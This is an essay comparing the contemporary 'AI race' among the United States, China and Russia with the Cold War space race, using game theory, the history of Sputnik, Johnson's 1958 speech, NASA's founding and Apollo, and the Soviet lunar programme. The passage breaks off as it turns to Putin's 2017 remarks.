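# The AI race between the United States, China and Russia compared with the Cold War space race

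## What makes a technology contest between states a race

In January 1958 Lyndon Johnson, then majority leader of the United States Senate, said that "control of space means control of the world" (*LBJ's Space Race*, The Space Review). In September 2017 Vladimir Putin, the president of Russia, told students that whoever leads in artificial intelligence (AI) "will be the ruler of the world" (*Putin*, Associated Press, 2017). Both men claimed that leading in one technology gives a state power over every other state, though the two technologies have little in common.

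The space race was the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union for firsts in spaceflight, from Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957 to the Moon landings that began in 1969. The term "AI race" describes the development of AI as a contest between states, above all the United States and China, that one of them can win. Unlike the space race, this development is still going on. Calling it a race is an interpretation, and whether it fits depends a good deal on how one defines a race.

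### Three conditions

In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, the security analyst Sam Roggeveen objects that the metaphor implies a finish line, a winner and a loser, and perhaps a decisive edge for the winner. These implications can serve as a test. A contest between states is a race in the strict sense if the prize goes mainly to the winner, both sides would recognise a finish line, and both are heading for the same one.

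The largest prize anyone has proposed for AI is a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The technology writer Dan Wang, quoted by Roggeveen, describes two ways a state might gain such a lead. A very advanced AI might cripple an adversary's command systems through cyberattack, or it might improve itself so quickly that its owner gains a scientific lead nobody can close. Wang doubts that either advantage would last. China trails the United States in AI, but not by years, so Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely, and the United States could not keep a monopoly on the technology, just as it could not keep one on the atomic bomb. The dispute is over whether the leader would stay alone in front for long enough to turn that position into lasting control.

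The finish line in a race to the Moon is easy to identify, because a person has either landed there or not. AI has no obvious equivalent, and Wang sees no "clear end point" at all. Those who do see one usually place it at superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that current methods of assessing AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether anyone had reached superintelligence.

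The third condition is that at least two competitors are trying to win. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the story of a US–Chinese race for global dominance largely a fiction on this ground. According to the passage, the story's stronger versions circulate almost only in the West, and the race that does exist is between mostly American companies. The space race had a similar problem at the start, since on President Dwight Eisenhower's account the United States was not competing when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Eisenhower said of the American satellite programme that "never has it been considered a race", while his deputy secretary of defense told colleagues that the Soviet programme's prime objective was to reach orbit first. Both remarks appear in *Sputnik and the Race for Space*.

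The same technology can meet the conditions at one time and not at another. Roggeveen's example is the atomic bomb. During the Second World War, who built it first mattered a great deal, because the war would have gone differently if Nazi Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had done so. It is much less clear that coming second, third or fourth made such a difference in the Cold War. For Roggeveen, whether AI is a race depends on how powerful a weapon one expects it to be, and on whether the United States and China are already in a struggle for survival or only competing for advantage.

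### Prestige, arms and adoption

Politicians use the word "race" for at least three kinds of contest. One is a race for prestige, in which countries compete to be seen coming first. The Moon landing is the usual example. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) attributes American innovation policy in the Cold War partly to "national prestige and ideological competition", although Johnson's 1958 statement based its case on control and never mentioned prestige. A race for prestige can have a clear finish line and still leave the loser's security much as it was.

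In an arms race, states compete for relative military strength. The contest has no natural end because each side can answer the other's new weapons with more of its own, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear missiles. Governments act on estimates of what the rival has, and these can be badly wrong. He and Heeks recall the "bomber gap" and the "missile gap", two supposed Soviet leads that shaped American policy and turned out to be fictional. They also distinguish the plain phrase "AI race" from "AI arms race" and "AI cold war". The last two phrases present the other country as a threat grave enough to justify exceptional measures, which political scientists call securitisation.

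Another kind of contest is the long competition to adopt a technology. *A Pebble in the AI Race* (2020) gives the example of electricity. Edison and Westinghouse took the first patents and their companies made many of the early profits, but companies and households all over the world now benefit from electricity. In such a contest, states compete in diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy and its armed forces, rather than in invention. Finland built its AI plan on this idea. It could not hope to beat the United States or China in the science, so it set out to be good at applying the results.

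Countries can still lead or lag in adopting a technology. Wang prefers to speak of the need to "win the AI future", which for the United States would mean more electric power, a revived manufacturing base and companies that know how to use AI. A country could do well at all of this without being first to build anything. Speakers cause confusion when they apply the urgency of an arms race to a contest over adoption, where arriving a year later may do little harm.

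### The security dilemma

States can end up racing even when none of them wants to. When one state takes steps to protect itself, it makes other states less safe, which respond in kind. The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for this in 1950, and Robert Jervis developed the idea in a 1978 article, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025).

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, helps explain the mechanism. Suppose states A and B can each race or hold back. The illustrative payoffs below run from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's listed first in each cell.

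| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B reasons the same way. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. A promise to hold back does not help unless someone can enforce it, because each side gains by breaking it.

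In a variant of this case, each state prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome, even racing alone, but still fears being the only one to hold back.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A's best choice now depends on what A expects B to do. If B holds back, A does better by holding back too (a payoff of 4 rather than 3), and if B races, A does better by racing (2 rather than 1). *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this a trust dilemma. Both sides holding back and both sides racing are its two Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its choice alone.

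The payoffs determine how much A must trust B before holding back. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will hold back, and treat the payoffs as amounts. Holding back is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If being the only one to hold back would be a disaster, worth −5 instead of 1, the threshold rises to seven eighths. A could then be 80% sure of B's restraint, prefer that both hold back, and still race. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth one point more than holding back at every value of *p*, so A would race however much it trusted B.

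AI makes it hard for a government to be confident that a rival is holding back. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, so a government has less evidence to judge by.

Researchers disagree about which table describes a race to superintelligence. *The Tragedy of Productivity* gives the security dilemma the structure of the first, in which each state has a reason to arm whatever the others do. *The Manhattan Trap* argues for the second, on the ground that such a race is so dangerous that a state should prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. Both works draw on the same article by Jervis. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise hold that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. The choice of table matters for policy. Inspections and reliable communication might be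 enough to secure restraint in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma the payoffs themselves have to change. The payoffs also depend on what leaders believe. A leader who thinks the winner will rule the world has a strong reason to race even if the rival is not racing, but that reason is weaker for a leader who thinks the winner may lose control of what it has built.

Another possibility is that both sides prefer racing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Each player earns 2 points per round if both are unsafe and 1 point if both are safe. If only one is unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock, and without further risk both players do better by being unsafe. The game then adds a risk of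 ruin that builds up through unsafe play. Once that risk can exceed about 13%, two safe players can expect to earn more over the whole game than two unsafe ones, although the unsafe choice still earns more in each single round. A fairly modest change in the estimated danger can therefore turn a contest that both sides are content with into one that both would be better off avoiding.

### Frontier models, compute and open weights

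An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers through training, in which a computer processes enormous amounts of text, images or other data, compares the model's output with the desired result, and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the group keeps changing. The term also appears in government documents, such as the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which has a section on "Secure Frontier Model Deployment".

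This arithmetic takes compute, the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Rendall and colleagues describe at least a decade in which ever-larger amounts of data and compute have steadily improved performance. Beyond training, models use compute each time they answer a user. Compute requires physical resources: chips, buildings and electricity. A government that wants to slow a rival can try to block chip sales much more easily than it can block the spread of research results.

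Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access, while others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Recipients still need compute to run these models. They may never see the training data, so "open-weight" is a more precise term than "open-source". Once the weights are public, the developer cannot take them back. Wang notes that Chinese open-weight models have customers abroad, including American technology companies. Each release slightly weakens the first condition of a race, because it gives everyone else part of the prize.

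### Two meanings of superintelligence

Researchers usually define superintelligence in relation to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would go far beyond that. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. AGI could lead quickly to superintelligence if AI systems took over designing better AI systems, which would then design better ones still, a process known as an intelligence explosion. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. This dispute matters to the idea of a race because a decisive advantage is far more plausible if AI improves suddenly than if it improves slowly with rivals close behind.

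The American government now uses the term "Super Intelligence" differently. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The full text, in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the same scope that "artificial intelligence" already had in federal law. That law covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to pursue goals set by people, including spam filters. "Super Intelligence" in this sense cannot be the finish line of a race, because countries already have systems that qualify.

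Trump's stated reason for the new term is that "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake". The White House said that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to use the term at their Washington summit, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*. The order has had little legal effect so far. It changes no statute and puts no obligation on private parties, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). It did give the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could enact. In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. A binding rule could conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to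 mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026).

Usage remains mixed. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on the same State Department web page, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Spelling gives readers some help, since the industry typically writes "superintelligence" and the administration writes "Super Intelligence".

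## Johnson's claim about space and the race to the Moon

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, a polished metal sphere 22 inches across that weighed 184 pounds. It circled the Earth every ninety minutes, sending radio signals that receivers on the ground could easily pick up. Both superpowers had promised a satellite for the International Geophysical Year, a programme of scientific cooperation from July 1957 to December 1958, and Americans had assumed theirs would come first. According to *Eisenhower for Our Time*, which includes the chapter *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, most of the worry was about the rocket. If the Soviet R-7 could put a satellite into orbit, it could also carry a nuclear warhead to a target in the United States.

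Sputnik was almost nine times as heavy as the satellite that the United States had announced. One British source suggested that a translator had misplaced a decimal point, the former Senate aide Glen Wilson recalls in *Legislative Origins of the National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* (1998), NASA's volume of recollections by people who worked on the law that created the agency. That explanation became untenable on 3 November, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 2, which weighed more than 1,100 pounds and carried a dog, Laika. On 6 December the first American attempt to launch a satellite failed when the Vanguard rocket exploded on its launch pad in front of the press.

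Johnson chaired a Senate subcommittee on military preparedness that had done nothing for years. Richard Russell, who headed its parent committee, let him revive it to investigate the missile and satellite programmes. Another Democrat, Stuart Symington, had demanded an inquiry by the full committee, but Russell and Johnson thought Symington would be too partisan. Symington was also a likely rival of Johnson's for the 1960 presidential nomination.

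The hearings opened on 25 November. Johnson said the Soviet launches had challenged American "supremacy and even our equality", according to Time's *Unpleasant Information*. By late January the subcommittee had heard 73 witnesses and filled 2,376 printed pages. The witnesses broadly agreed that the United States could have done better if it had given its satellite a higher priority, and that satellites had military as well as scientific uses, but they disagreed on who should run a space programme.

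### "Masters of infinity"

Johnson summed up the inquiry for Democratic senators on 7 January 1958, before the Senate convened. The LBJ Library's *1958 Chronology* lists the speech as a Democratic message on the state of the Union, two days before the president gave his own.

The Space Review quotes Johnson at greatest length. He said that those who controlled space, the "masters of infinity", could cause drought and flood, change the tides, raise sea levels and turn temperate climates frigid by diverting the Gulf Stream. *The Inherent Limitations of Spacepower* (Billman, 1997) quotes another passage, in which Johnson called this control more certain and more total than any won by "weapons or troops of occupation". This is an unusually clear description of a decisive advantage, since a country could not resist a rival able to freeze its farmland.

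Johnson attributed the claim to "leaders in the field of science". He told the senators that they now had these leaders' appraisal on record, and that it made the bookkeeping of budget officials irrelevant. The attribution gave the claim considerable authority, probably more than the hearings could support, since they had dealt mainly with missiles, organisation and education. The first witness, the physicist Edward Teller, said that he did not really know why he wanted to go to the Moon and was just curious. Horace Busby, one of Johnson's writers, wrote the speech. George Reedy, Johnson's senior adviser, compared listening to it to hearing an Old Testament prophet. The heaviest satellite in orbit at the time weighed about half a ton, and the published extracts do not explain how anyone would move an ocean current from orbit.

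Two months later, President Eisenhower's scientific advisers considered the military uses of space. In *Introduction to Outer Space* (1958), the President's Science Advisory Committee recommended a measured pace and rejected the idea of using satellites to carry bombs, because a bomb released from a satellite does not drop. It moves at the satellite's speed and stays in the same orbit. To bring it down, its owner has to fire a rocket to slow it when the orbit lines up with the target, whereas a missile on the ground can be launched at any time.

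Some senior Air Force officers shared Johnson's view. In February 1957, months before Sputnik, Bernard Schriever, who ran the service's missile programme, told a scientific meeting that the nation's safety might one day depend on "space superiority" (*Schriever's "Space Superiority" Speech* reprints the address). Brigadier General Homer Boushey predicted in January 1958 that either Russia or the United States would have a rocket base on the Moon within ten years, and that it could inflict "sure and massive destruction" on the Earth. Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, wrote in *Space Control and National Security* (1958) that the United States had to gain and keep the ability to control space. These officers knew rockets, but the Air Force also stood to run any programme based on their views. Boushey's base would have been a poor weapon, because a rocket from the Moon would typically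 take two or three days to arrive, compared with about half an hour for a missile fired from Soviet territory.

Johnson's other well-known remark about space compares it with older routes to power. In the version in National History Day's *Political Speeches*, the Roman Empire controlled the world because it could build roads, the British Empire dominated because it had ships, and Americans were powerful in the air age because they had airplanes. Now the communists had "a foothold in outer space". The remark seems to predate the January speech, though writers sometimes conflate the two. Johnson then complained of being told that the United States would put up a better satellite "next year", perhaps with chrome trim and automatic windshield wipers, which places the remark in late 1957.

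The comparison is weaker than it looks, because roads and ships took soldiers, officials and goods to the places that Rome and Britain wanted to govern, while an orbit leads back to where it began. Being in orbit helps a state rule other people only if it can do something from there that they cannot prevent or answer, and whether it could was in dispute.

Johnson's own proposals did not quite fit his claim that controlling space would bring command of the world's weather, since a country that expects to win such power does not normally offer to share it. On 14 January, a week after the speech, he urged Eisenhower to sponsor a United Nations effort to control space, according to the LBJ Library. Later that month he described a new agreement with the Soviet Union on exchanges of students and scientists as a first step towards exploring space together. Johnson may have cared more about keeping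 the Soviet Union from controlling space than about the United States doing so.

### "Clobber the Republicans"

In a 1992 interview printed in the NASA volume, Reedy was unusually frank about how the campaign began. For about two weeks after Sputnik he had let the matter "vegetate". Then Charles Brewton, a former aide to another Democratic senator, came to see him in Texas. Brewton said that the issue could clobber the Republicans, lead to tremendous advances and elect Lyndon Johnson president. When Reedy replied that Johnson was not interested in the presidency, Brewton said he would settle for clobbering the Republicans. They drove into the hills near Austin, where Brewton talked about space until Reedy was convinced. Reedy then sat up most of the night reading about it.

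On 17 October Reedy sent Johnson a long memo urging him "to plunge heavily into this one". Reedy wrote that "the race for control of the universe has started" and argued that the nation that conquered outer space would dominate the world of the future. The central claim of the January speech therefore came from a political adviser, more than five weeks before the subcommittee heard its first witness.

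In the memo, Reedy also told Johnson to gather the facts and present them without hysteria or partisanship. Johnson did so, at least in form. He worked closely with the Republican senator Styles Bridges, and the subcommittee passed its seventeen recommendations unanimously. *Eisenhower for Our Time* points out that this restraint was also politically useful. Symington wanted to blame Eisenhower for the missile programme and Republicans wanted to blame the previous president, Harry Truman, so a senator who blamed nobody would look presidential beside them. But on 20 January Eisenhower's assistant Sherman Adams accused the Democrats of "politicking with national defense".

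Johnson may have believed what he was saying. His change of position looks opportunistic, because Time noted in November 1957 that he had been "trumpeting economy" only the previous summer, but Sputnik changed other people's minds too. In Texas Standard's *Why Apollo 11 Wouldn't Have Happened Without Lyndon Johnson*, John Logsdon, the historian who interviewed Reedy, reads the memo as a case for doing something worthwhile that would also help Johnson to become president. By 1992 Reedy himself felt some uneasiness that the country had gone too fast, and he asked whether it would have lost anything by proceeding "along the orderly lines of scientific research".

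### What Eisenhower knew

Eisenhower denied that there had been a race, and the history of the American satellite supports him. The army could probably have launched a satellite before Sputnik. In September 1956 its Jupiter-C rocket climbed to 682 miles, high enough to release a satellite, but officials had warned its designer, Wernher von Braun, not to put one in the nose cone. A few days after Sputnik, the deputy secretary of defense, Donald Quarles, told Eisenhower that the army's Redstone rocket could have put a satellite into orbit "a year or more ago".

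The administration had deliberately chosen the slower Vanguard project. Because Vanguard used a new rocket with no military role, the United States could share its scientific results freely, and the work would not interfere with the missile programmes. Eisenhower later admitted that it would have been easier to use the Redstone from the beginning. In effect, the United States lost a contest for prestige in 1957 without knowing it had entered one.

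Coming second also had an advantage for the United States. Eisenhower wanted satellites mainly for spying, and a satellite has to pass over other countries' territory. The Soviet Union had protested when American balloons drifted across it. But Sputnik flew over dozens of countries and none objected, so the Soviet government could hardly complain when American satellites did the same. The day before the president's first press conference on Sputnik, the view in the White House was that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally".

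Eisenhower's calm rested partly on secret photographs. Since 1956 the U-2, an American spy plane, had been flying over the Soviet Union at 70,000 feet, photographing a strip 125 miles wide on each flight. The pictures indicated that Soviet intercontinental missiles were still at an early stage of testing, with no preparations for deploying them, and that the Soviet lead was at most a few months. Allen Dulles, head of the Central Intelligence Agency, advised Eisenhower to reveal that such flights were possible. Eisenhower refused because doing so would have put the programme at risk.

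The Soviet rocket's power was partly a sign of weakness, though Eisenhower did not know this at the time. Soviet engineers had not yet learned to make small instruments or light alloys, so they needed an enormous rocket to lift anything useful. Their guidance systems were also behind the American ones.

The Gaither Committee, a panel of outside experts, did not have the U-2 evidence. Eisenhower had appointed it to study shelters against nuclear attack, but it reviewed all of defence policy instead. It assumed that the Soviet Union was already ahead in intercontinental missiles and warned that American bombers might be almost completely vulnerable by 1959. It proposed raising the planned number of American intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600, as part of a programme costing three to five billion dollars a year. The historian David Snead has criticised the committee for never asking how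 likely the Soviet Union was to attack. The committee's findings leaked in December 1957, and Eisenhower eventually accepted an increase of about two billion dollars that he thought unnecessary.

Johnson's hearings added to the same fear. Reedy remembered leaving one with the impression that the Soviet Union had at least twelve times as many missiles as the United States. The figures turned out to be based on the false assumption that Soviet factories were making every missile they could. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the subcommittee a week after Johnson's speech that the public had formed the "mistaken conclusion" that the United States was militarily inferior.

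The supposed "missile gap" nevertheless became an issue in the 1960 election, which John F. Kennedy won with Johnson as his running mate. In August 1960 the United States recovered the first film from its secret photographic satellite, Corona. That one mission covered more Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 flights. By 1961 American intelligence had sharply cut its estimates, and the Soviet Union had in fact deployed only a handful of intercontinental missiles. The satellite did give the United States a kind of power, but its photographs showed that the feared Soviet lead in missiles did not exist.

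Historians agree that Eisenhower was largely right about the missiles, but they differ on how alarmed the public was. In *The Sputnik Challenge*, Robert Divine defends Eisenhower's decisions but faults him for failing to convince Americans that all was well. Yanek Mieczkowski argues that the "vast majority" of Americans did not panic, and that the sense of crisis came from politicians and journalists, as well as from a defence industry and a scientific community that hoped for government money.

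The evidence does not clearly settle whether the public panicked. Eisenhower's approval fell from 79% in January 1957 to 57% in November, but the economy was weakening and he had just sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce school desegregation. He later recalled a "wave of near-hysteria", though he may have been thinking of the newspapers. Reedy's story fits Mieczkowski's version fairly well, since the man who foresees public fear in it is a political operative looking for an issue. The phrase "Sputnik moment", which Americans have since applied to Chinese advances in AI, presupposes that the public panicked.

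### From the speech to NASA

Most of the pressure for a new space law came from Congress. Eisenhower was reluctant, and the Pentagon saw civilian exploration as a distraction from weapons. But his advisers came to support a civilian agency in March 1958, and on 2 April he asked Congress to create one from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a research body founded in 1915.

The Senate and the White House disagreed mainly over a powerful policy board, which Johnson's committee wanted and Eisenhower thought would usurp his authority. When the two men met on 7 July, Johnson proposed that the president chair the board, and Eisenhower accepted. He signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act on 29 July, and NASA opened on 1 October.

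The Act separated civilian exploration from military work and provided for international cooperation. If Congress had taken the January speech literally, it might have put the Air Force in charge of space. The armed forces kept their own programmes, including the spy satellites, but civilians ran the part of the American effort that the world could see. Reedy thought that without Johnson the response to Sputnik could well have been just a bigger missile programme. In November 1958, at the White House's request, Johnson went to the United Nations to speak for the peaceful use of space.

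Guyford Stever, a scientist who had advised the Air Force, told the 1992 workshop that the United States would have had a smaller space programme if the Defense Department had launched the first satellite, because people would have seen no reason to get excited when Sputnik followed.

### Choosing the Moon

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. The following week, an invasion of Cuba by CIA-trained exiles collapsed at the Bay of Pigs. On 20 April Kennedy, now president, sent a one-page memo to Johnson, his vice president. He asked whether the United States could beat the Soviet Union with a laboratory in orbit, a trip around the Moon, or a Moon landing with or without a crew. He also asked whether any other programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win".

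Kennedy wanted a goal that favored the United States. The Soviet Union had more powerful rockets, so it would probably win any contest that existing rockets could decide, such as putting up a small space station. Landing a crew on the Moon was harder, but it would cancel the Soviet lead because neither country had a rocket big enough. Von Braun, who had moved to NASA with his team, wrote to Johnson that the United States had only a "sporting chance" of being first to send a crew around the Moon, but an excellent chance of being first to land one, since the Soviet Union would need a rocket about ten times as powerful as any it had for a landing.

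Johnson replied on 28 April that the Soviet Union was ahead in "world prestige", although the United States had greater resources and, with a strong effort, could conceivably be first on the Moon by 1966 or 1967. He warned that if the country did not act soon, the Soviet Union would gain a lasting margin of control "over space and over men's minds". His reply did not mention floods or the Gulf Stream. Three years earlier, he had claimed that whoever controlled space would have physical power over the Earth. He was now claiming that successes in space would impress people, which was much easier to defend.

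Johnson also sounded out the leaders of both parties in Congress, so Kennedy knew he would have the votes. On 25 May 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely before the decade was out. In November 1962 he privately told James Webb, the head of NASA, that the landing should be the agency's top priority. Otherwise, he said, the government should not be spending this kind of money, because he was "not that interested in space".

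Apollo, the programme that carried out the landings, cost about $25 billion in total, or more than $200 billion in today's money. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at roughly 4.4% in 1966, many times what it is now. A Harris poll in 1969 found that most Americans thought Apollo had cost too much, according to *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of space in American foreign policy. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin became the first people to walk on the Moon on 20 July that year, and the last crew left it in December 1972.

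### The Soviet lunar programme

For more than three years after Kennedy's speech, the United States was more or less alone in the race to the Moon. The Soviet Union kept achieving firsts in Earth orbit, including the first woman in space and the first spacewalk, but its leaders did not formally approve a crewed Moon landing until August 1964. Even then, they split the work between two rival design bureaus. Sergei Korolev, the engineer behind Sputnik, was to land a cosmonaut, while Vladimir Chelomei's bureau was to fly a crew around the Moon without landing. The two programmes used different rockets and competed for the same scarce funds, and Korolev died in January 1966.

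Korolev's rocket, the N1, was nearly as large as the American Saturn V and had thirty engines in its first stage. To save time and money, the programme never built a stand for test-firing the whole stage, so engineers had to look for its faults in flight. All four launches failed, between February 1969 and November 1972. On the second, on 3 July 1969, the rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad, less than three weeks before Armstrong's landing. The government halted the programme in 1974.

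The Soviet Union had never told the public that its Moon landing programme existed. American spy satellites had photographed the N1 Moon rocket on its pad, so intelligence officials knew roughly what the Soviets were doing, but their findings were secret too. After 1969 Soviet spokesmen maintained that their country had preferred robots and orbiting stations all along, and a fair number of Western commentators concluded that there had been no race. The truth came out only around 1989, when Soviet officials began to discuss the programme and visiting American engineers saw a surviving lunar lander in Moscow.

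The Moon race therefore meets two of the three conditions for a race. It had a recognisable finish line, and the rivals were heading for the same one, though only from 1964. For the three years before that, the American public paid for a race based on a guess about Soviet intentions. The guess later came true, quite possibly because Apollo gave the Soviet Union a reason to compete.

### From the 1963 offer to Apollo–Soyuz

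Kennedy tried to replace the race with a joint mission to the Moon. He suggested it to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in Vienna in June 1961, and on 20 September 1963 he made the offer publicly at the United Nations, asking why a flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition". By then, critics at home were attacking Apollo's cost, and relations with the Soviet Union had improved since the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A joint mission would have spread the cost and removed the risk of losing the race.

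The Soviet government gave no formal answer. It had reason to be wary, because joint work on rockets would have shown the Americans how few missiles it had. Khrushchev's son later said that his father was coming round to the idea. Members of Congress disliked it and barred NASA, in its next budget, from spending money on a joint landing without their consent. Kennedy died on 22 November, and Khrushchev fell from power the following October. Apollo became something of a memorial to Kennedy, which made it harder for Johnson, his successor, to share or cancel the program.

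Before either side landed anyone on the Moon, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that no state could own it. When the Soviet probe Luna 2 struck the Moon in September 1959, newspapers asked whether Moscow might now claim it. The State Department answered that planting a flag was not enough, but it had no view on what would be. The Outer Space Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 27 January 1967, settled the question by barring states from claiming the Moon or any other part of space as their territory. It also bars them from putting nuclear weapons into orbit, and from building military bases or testing weapons on the Moon. The treaty allows other military uses of space, including spy satellites and missiles that pass through space on their way to a target.

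According to The Space Review, Johnson proposed the treaty because the Vietnam War had left him short of money, and the treaty let both sides cut their spending by removing the main prizes. The timing fits up to a point, since NASA's budget had begun to fall by then. But Apollo still went on to land on the Moon, and the Soviet Union was still launching the N1 almost six years after the treaty. Both governments were paying for the prestige of being first, which the treaty did not remove. It did remove the prize that Boushey and others had described in 1958, legal possession of the high ground. The two sides could give that up fairly easily because neither had found a use for it that justified the cost.

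The United States and the Soviet Union could also check on each other. A base on the Moon is hard to hide, and both countries had satellites and radar to watch launches. In 1972 they agreed not to interfere with the satellites each used to verify limits on nuclear arms. The Pentagon's spending on military space programmes fell from $6 billion in 1969 to $3.8 billion in 1975, according to figures in *The Province of All Mankind*.

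In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz, and the two crews shook hands in orbit. Engineers had spent three years working out a common docking system, visiting each other's space centres and exchanging designs that had once been secret. People often treat the flight as the end of the space race. But the goodwill did not last long. Late that year the Soviet Union resumed testing anti-satellite weapons, and the United States began developing a new one of its own.

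### What winning brought

Johnson was among the first to announce victory, saying in August 1964, after an American probe had sent back close-up pictures of the Moon, that the United States had "achieved fully the leadership" it had lacked a few years before (*Remarks Following a Briefing With Space Scientists on the Successful Flight*). But leadership in space did not bring control of the world in the years that followed. The day after these remarks, North Vietnamese boats attacked an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin, and Johnson was soon fighting a large war against a country with no space programme. The United States put twelve men on the Moon between 1969 and 1972 but could not win in Vietnam. Over the same period the Soviet Union, having lost the race to the Moon, caught up with the United States in the number of its intercontinental missiles.

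The prestige was real, though nobody has found a good way to measure it. Hundreds of millions of people watched the first landing on television. In one of his last acts as president, Johnson sent every world leader a copy of "Earthrise", the photograph of Earth that the Apollo 8 crew took from lunar orbit in December 1968. According to the LBJ Library's *For the Benefit of All*, the recipients included Fidel Castro of Cuba and Ho Chi Minh of North Vietnam. There is no sign that it changed either man's policy, and admiration, though valuable, seldom makes a government give up something it considers vital.

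The economic returns came largely from programmes that attracted less attention than Apollo. Eilene Galloway, who advised Johnson's committee, thought satellite communication was the best benefit, and by 1962 Congress had passed a law to set up a commercial system. Weather forecasting and navigation followed a similar course. Apollo did help the young microchip industry, since its guidance computer used a large share of the country's early integrated circuits. The Space Review's *Apollo and America's Cold War (part 2)* describes how Johnson also saw the programme as a way to modernise the South. The new centres in Texas, Alabama and Florida brought skilled jobs.

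Johnson liked to tell people that the trip to the Moon had given them Teflon for their frying pans, according to Time's *Pioneers in Love with the Frontier*. But a DuPont chemist had discovered Teflon in 1938. Reedy remembered the frying-pan claim as a sign that "we were looking for excuses".

The winner was not the only country to make these gains. Other countries bought satellite services or built their own satellites, and the Soviet Union had communications, weather and spy satellites even though it lost the race to the Moon. Landing first also gave the United States no means of keeping others out of space. It had little effect on the military balance, because each side had enough missiles, many of them in silos and submarines, to destroy the other even after being attacked. No state has learned to control droughts or ocean currents from orbit.

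A more modest version of Johnson's claim has held up better. In the 1991 Gulf War, American satellites warned of Iraqi missile launches, carried messages and guided troops across a desert without landmarks. The Global Positioning System had only sixteen satellites then, but it could fix a position to within about sixty feet. Commentators called the conflict the first space war. Six years later Billman, an American officer, compared it with the First World War, in which aircraft mostly observed for the armies below. He thought space forces might eventually become dominant, as air forces had.

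Even in 1991, though, satellites only made tanks, aircraft and artillery more effective, and the coalition still had to send an army to drive the Iraqis out of Kuwait. The advantage came from decades of building satellites and training soldiers to use them, which is closer to adopting a technology than to winning a race. It was also greatest against an enemy that had no satellites and no way of attacking American ones. It would have been much less secure against the Soviet Union, because satellites follow predictable paths and the Soviet military had been practising how to destroy them since the 1960s.

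## Putin's claim about AI and Russia's position

Putin made his claim about AI to schoolchildren on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, during an "open lesson" in Yaroslavl, a city northeast of Moscow. The Kremlin expected more than a million pupils to watch online. Johnson had made his claim about space to Democratic senators.

The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) was about choosing a career, and pupils saw videos about nuclear icebreakers, telemedicine and a launch centre for super-heavy rockets. Putin's opening remarks were largely about competition. He said other countries had larger populations, better technology and more effective administration, so Russia had to make "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty. He listed some promising fields, including space exploration, energy, biology and cognitive science, but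 not AI.

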